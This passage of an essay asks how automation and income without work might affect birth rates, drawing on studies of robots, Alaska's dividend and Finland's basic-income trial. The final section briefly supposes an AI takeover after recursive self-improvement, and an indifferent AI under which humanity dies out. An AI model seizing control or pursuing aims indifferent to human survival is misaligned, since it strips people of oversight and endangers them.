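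The differences between countries are harder to trust. *Robot Production and Human Reproduction* (Matysiak, Bellani and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of 247 regions, found positive effects in German-speaking countries and negative ones in central and eastern Europe. The later study, which used fewer countries, found roughly the reverse.

Many of the negative effects in both studies were at younger ages, and some of the positive ones were among women over 35, so some people may be having children later rather than fewer children. Births often recover in this way after a recession. But Matysiak and colleagues cite research on the United States in which unemployment predicted the fall in births during the recession after 2008, and then predicted a rebound that never came. By then, many displaced workers had found new jobs, but worse ones. If insecurity lasts for most of the years in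 which people could have children, a postponed birth may never happen.

### Income without work

Since 1982 Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend, usually one or two thousand dollars, from a fund built on oil revenue. This is the longest-running test in a rich country of what people do with money they didn't work for. Cowan and Douds (2022), in *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility*, found that larger payments led to more births over the next two years, especially among poorer women. Some of those women may have had the same number of children sooner.

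However, Alaskans who receive the dividend still work. Jones and Marinescu found that it had no effect on overall employment, although part-time work increased by 1.8 percentage points. Alaska therefore shows how a modest bonus affects people who have wages or hope to earn them, whereas a post-labour society would give people an income in place of wages.

In a more rigorous test, Finland's government randomly chose 2,000 unemployed people in December 2016 and paid them €560 a month for two years from January 2017, whether or not they found work. *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women* (Simanainen, 2025) compared births among the women under 40 in the experiment with births among similar women outside it.

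| | Had a child, without basic income | Had a child, with basic income |
|---|---|---|
| Women who received it, by month 24 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Women who received it, by month 40 | 13.6% | 11.2% |
| Women whose partners received it, by month 40 | 23.0% | 30.1% |

The payment seems to have reduced births among women who received it and increased births among women whose partners did. Simanainen's explanation is that it mostly replaced unemployment benefits, so it gave little extra to a woman who stayed at home. A woman who found a job kept the payment on top of her wage, but only for two years, so she had a good reason to put off having a child. When her partner received it instead, the household might gain income and she had no such reason to wait.

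If that explanation is right, full automation would remove the part of the effect that lowered births, because nobody would have to give up wages to raise a child. A secure income would then tend to raise the birth rate. But the experiment included only 126 women with partners, and only about nine more of them gave birth than we would expect from the comparison group. By month 40, the evidence that recipients had fewer children also falls short of the usual standards.

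Most other studies have found small effects. Simanainen describes two North American income experiments of the 1970s in which births fell in Gary, Indiana, and rose in Manitoba. Research on these experiments as a whole has found no effect. Lottery winners have slightly more children. Payments tied to having a child raise births a little more reliably. When Spain introduced a universal child benefit, births rose by 3 percent, and they fell by 6 percent after the government cancelled it. A 3 percent rise would take a country from 1.3 births per woman to 1.34, so payments on this scale would not save a population shrinking as fast as Kak predicts.

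Larger sums have disappointed governments too. South Korea spent almost $270 billion over sixteen years to encourage births, about $40,000 per birth, and its fertility rate is still below 0.8. Singapore has committed about $5.5 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives this financial year, after its rate fell to a record low of 0.87. These programmes paid part of the cost of a child, but parents still had to fit children around long working hours.

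### What could change if nobody had a job

Much of what makes children expensive today comes from work. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick mention lengthy education, demanding careers and the amount parents expect to invest in each child. A society without jobs would give parents far more time, and children would not need expensive schooling to compete for careers. This undermines Kak's reasoning. While most people still earn a living, parents may fear that their child will be unemployed, because unemployment brings poverty and low status. Where nobody works and everyone has a secure income, unemployment need not bring either.

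That depends on the income being secure. If parents thought their children would live on whatever a government or a few owners chose to give them, they might have a better reason to hesitate than the one Kak gives. Parents might also keep competing after the jobs were gone, pushing their children just as hard towards the few roles in which customers still wanted a person, or towards political influence.

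Machines could also do much of the work of raising children. Today's robots are far from able to look after a toddler, so this may come well after AI has taken over office work. It might matter most in East Asia, if Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick are right that low birth rates there come partly from an unequal division of work at home. Better fertility medicine would help people who start trying for children too late, but not people who don't want any.

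The same machines would make life without children more attractive. AI companions could make it easier to live without a partner, and AI care in old age would weaken one of the traditional reasons to have a family. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick think smartphones have sped up the fall in births more than they have caused it. An AI companion is a closer substitute for a partner than a phone is, so its effect could be larger, but this is speculation. Births might also fall proportionally less than the number of couples. In the American robot study, a rise in births outside marriage offset most of the fall in births within it, and a robot that could help with a baby would make single parenthood easier.

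Births seem most likely to fall during the transition, when people are losing their jobs and don't yet know what will replace their wages. Recessions have reduced births, and the European evidence suggests that the fall would be largest among the least educated. What happens afterwards is much less certain, because no large population has ever had plenty of money and time but no work.

Governments might also lose interest in raising the birth rate. China, which once limited most couples to one or two children, now taxes condoms at 13 percent and pays parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three. Governments want more births partly because they expect to need workers and taxpayers to support the old. If machines could do that, a shrinking population would cause fewer problems, and a government could let the population shrink indefinitely without pressuring anyone to have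 fewer children.

### Generations against years

People have about 132.5 million babies a year, and the population grows by roughly 70 million, so about 62 million people die each year. If births halved overnight, they would still slightly outnumber deaths. If nobody had a child for ten years, more than 90 percent of today's population would still be alive at the end.

Recursive self-improvement could transform AI in much less time. In their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Even if they were wrong by twenty years, it would arrive within a single human generation. If self-improvement led to an AI takeover, people's survival would depend on the AI's aims long before birth rates had made much difference. Even if each generation of AI took a year,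 hundreds could pass before Kak's date.

Fertility matters more if that danger passes or never arrives. If people keep control of AI and share its output, and the average stays near 1.6 births per woman, the result within a few centuries would be a post-labour society with far fewer people. The population could shrink this much without killing or starvation. People would also have plenty of time to encourage larger families if they decided their society was too small. At 2.5 births per woman, its population would double about every 120 years.

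Low birth rates could also matter if self-improvement faded before machines could do research alone. In Jones's equation, steady progress needs a growing supply of researchers, and a shrinking population would eventually provide fewer of them. Progress in automation would then slow just as the shortage of workers made it more valuable.

Whether the survivors of a disaster recovered would depend on their birth rate. A population of five thousand growing by 1 percent a year could reach billions again, but at 1.3 births per woman it would fall to about fifty in under 300 years. Farmers who had lost modern medicine and contraception would probably have large families. If an indifferent AI kept the survivors comfortable, they might have fewer children, and humanity could die out without the AI deciding to kill anyone.
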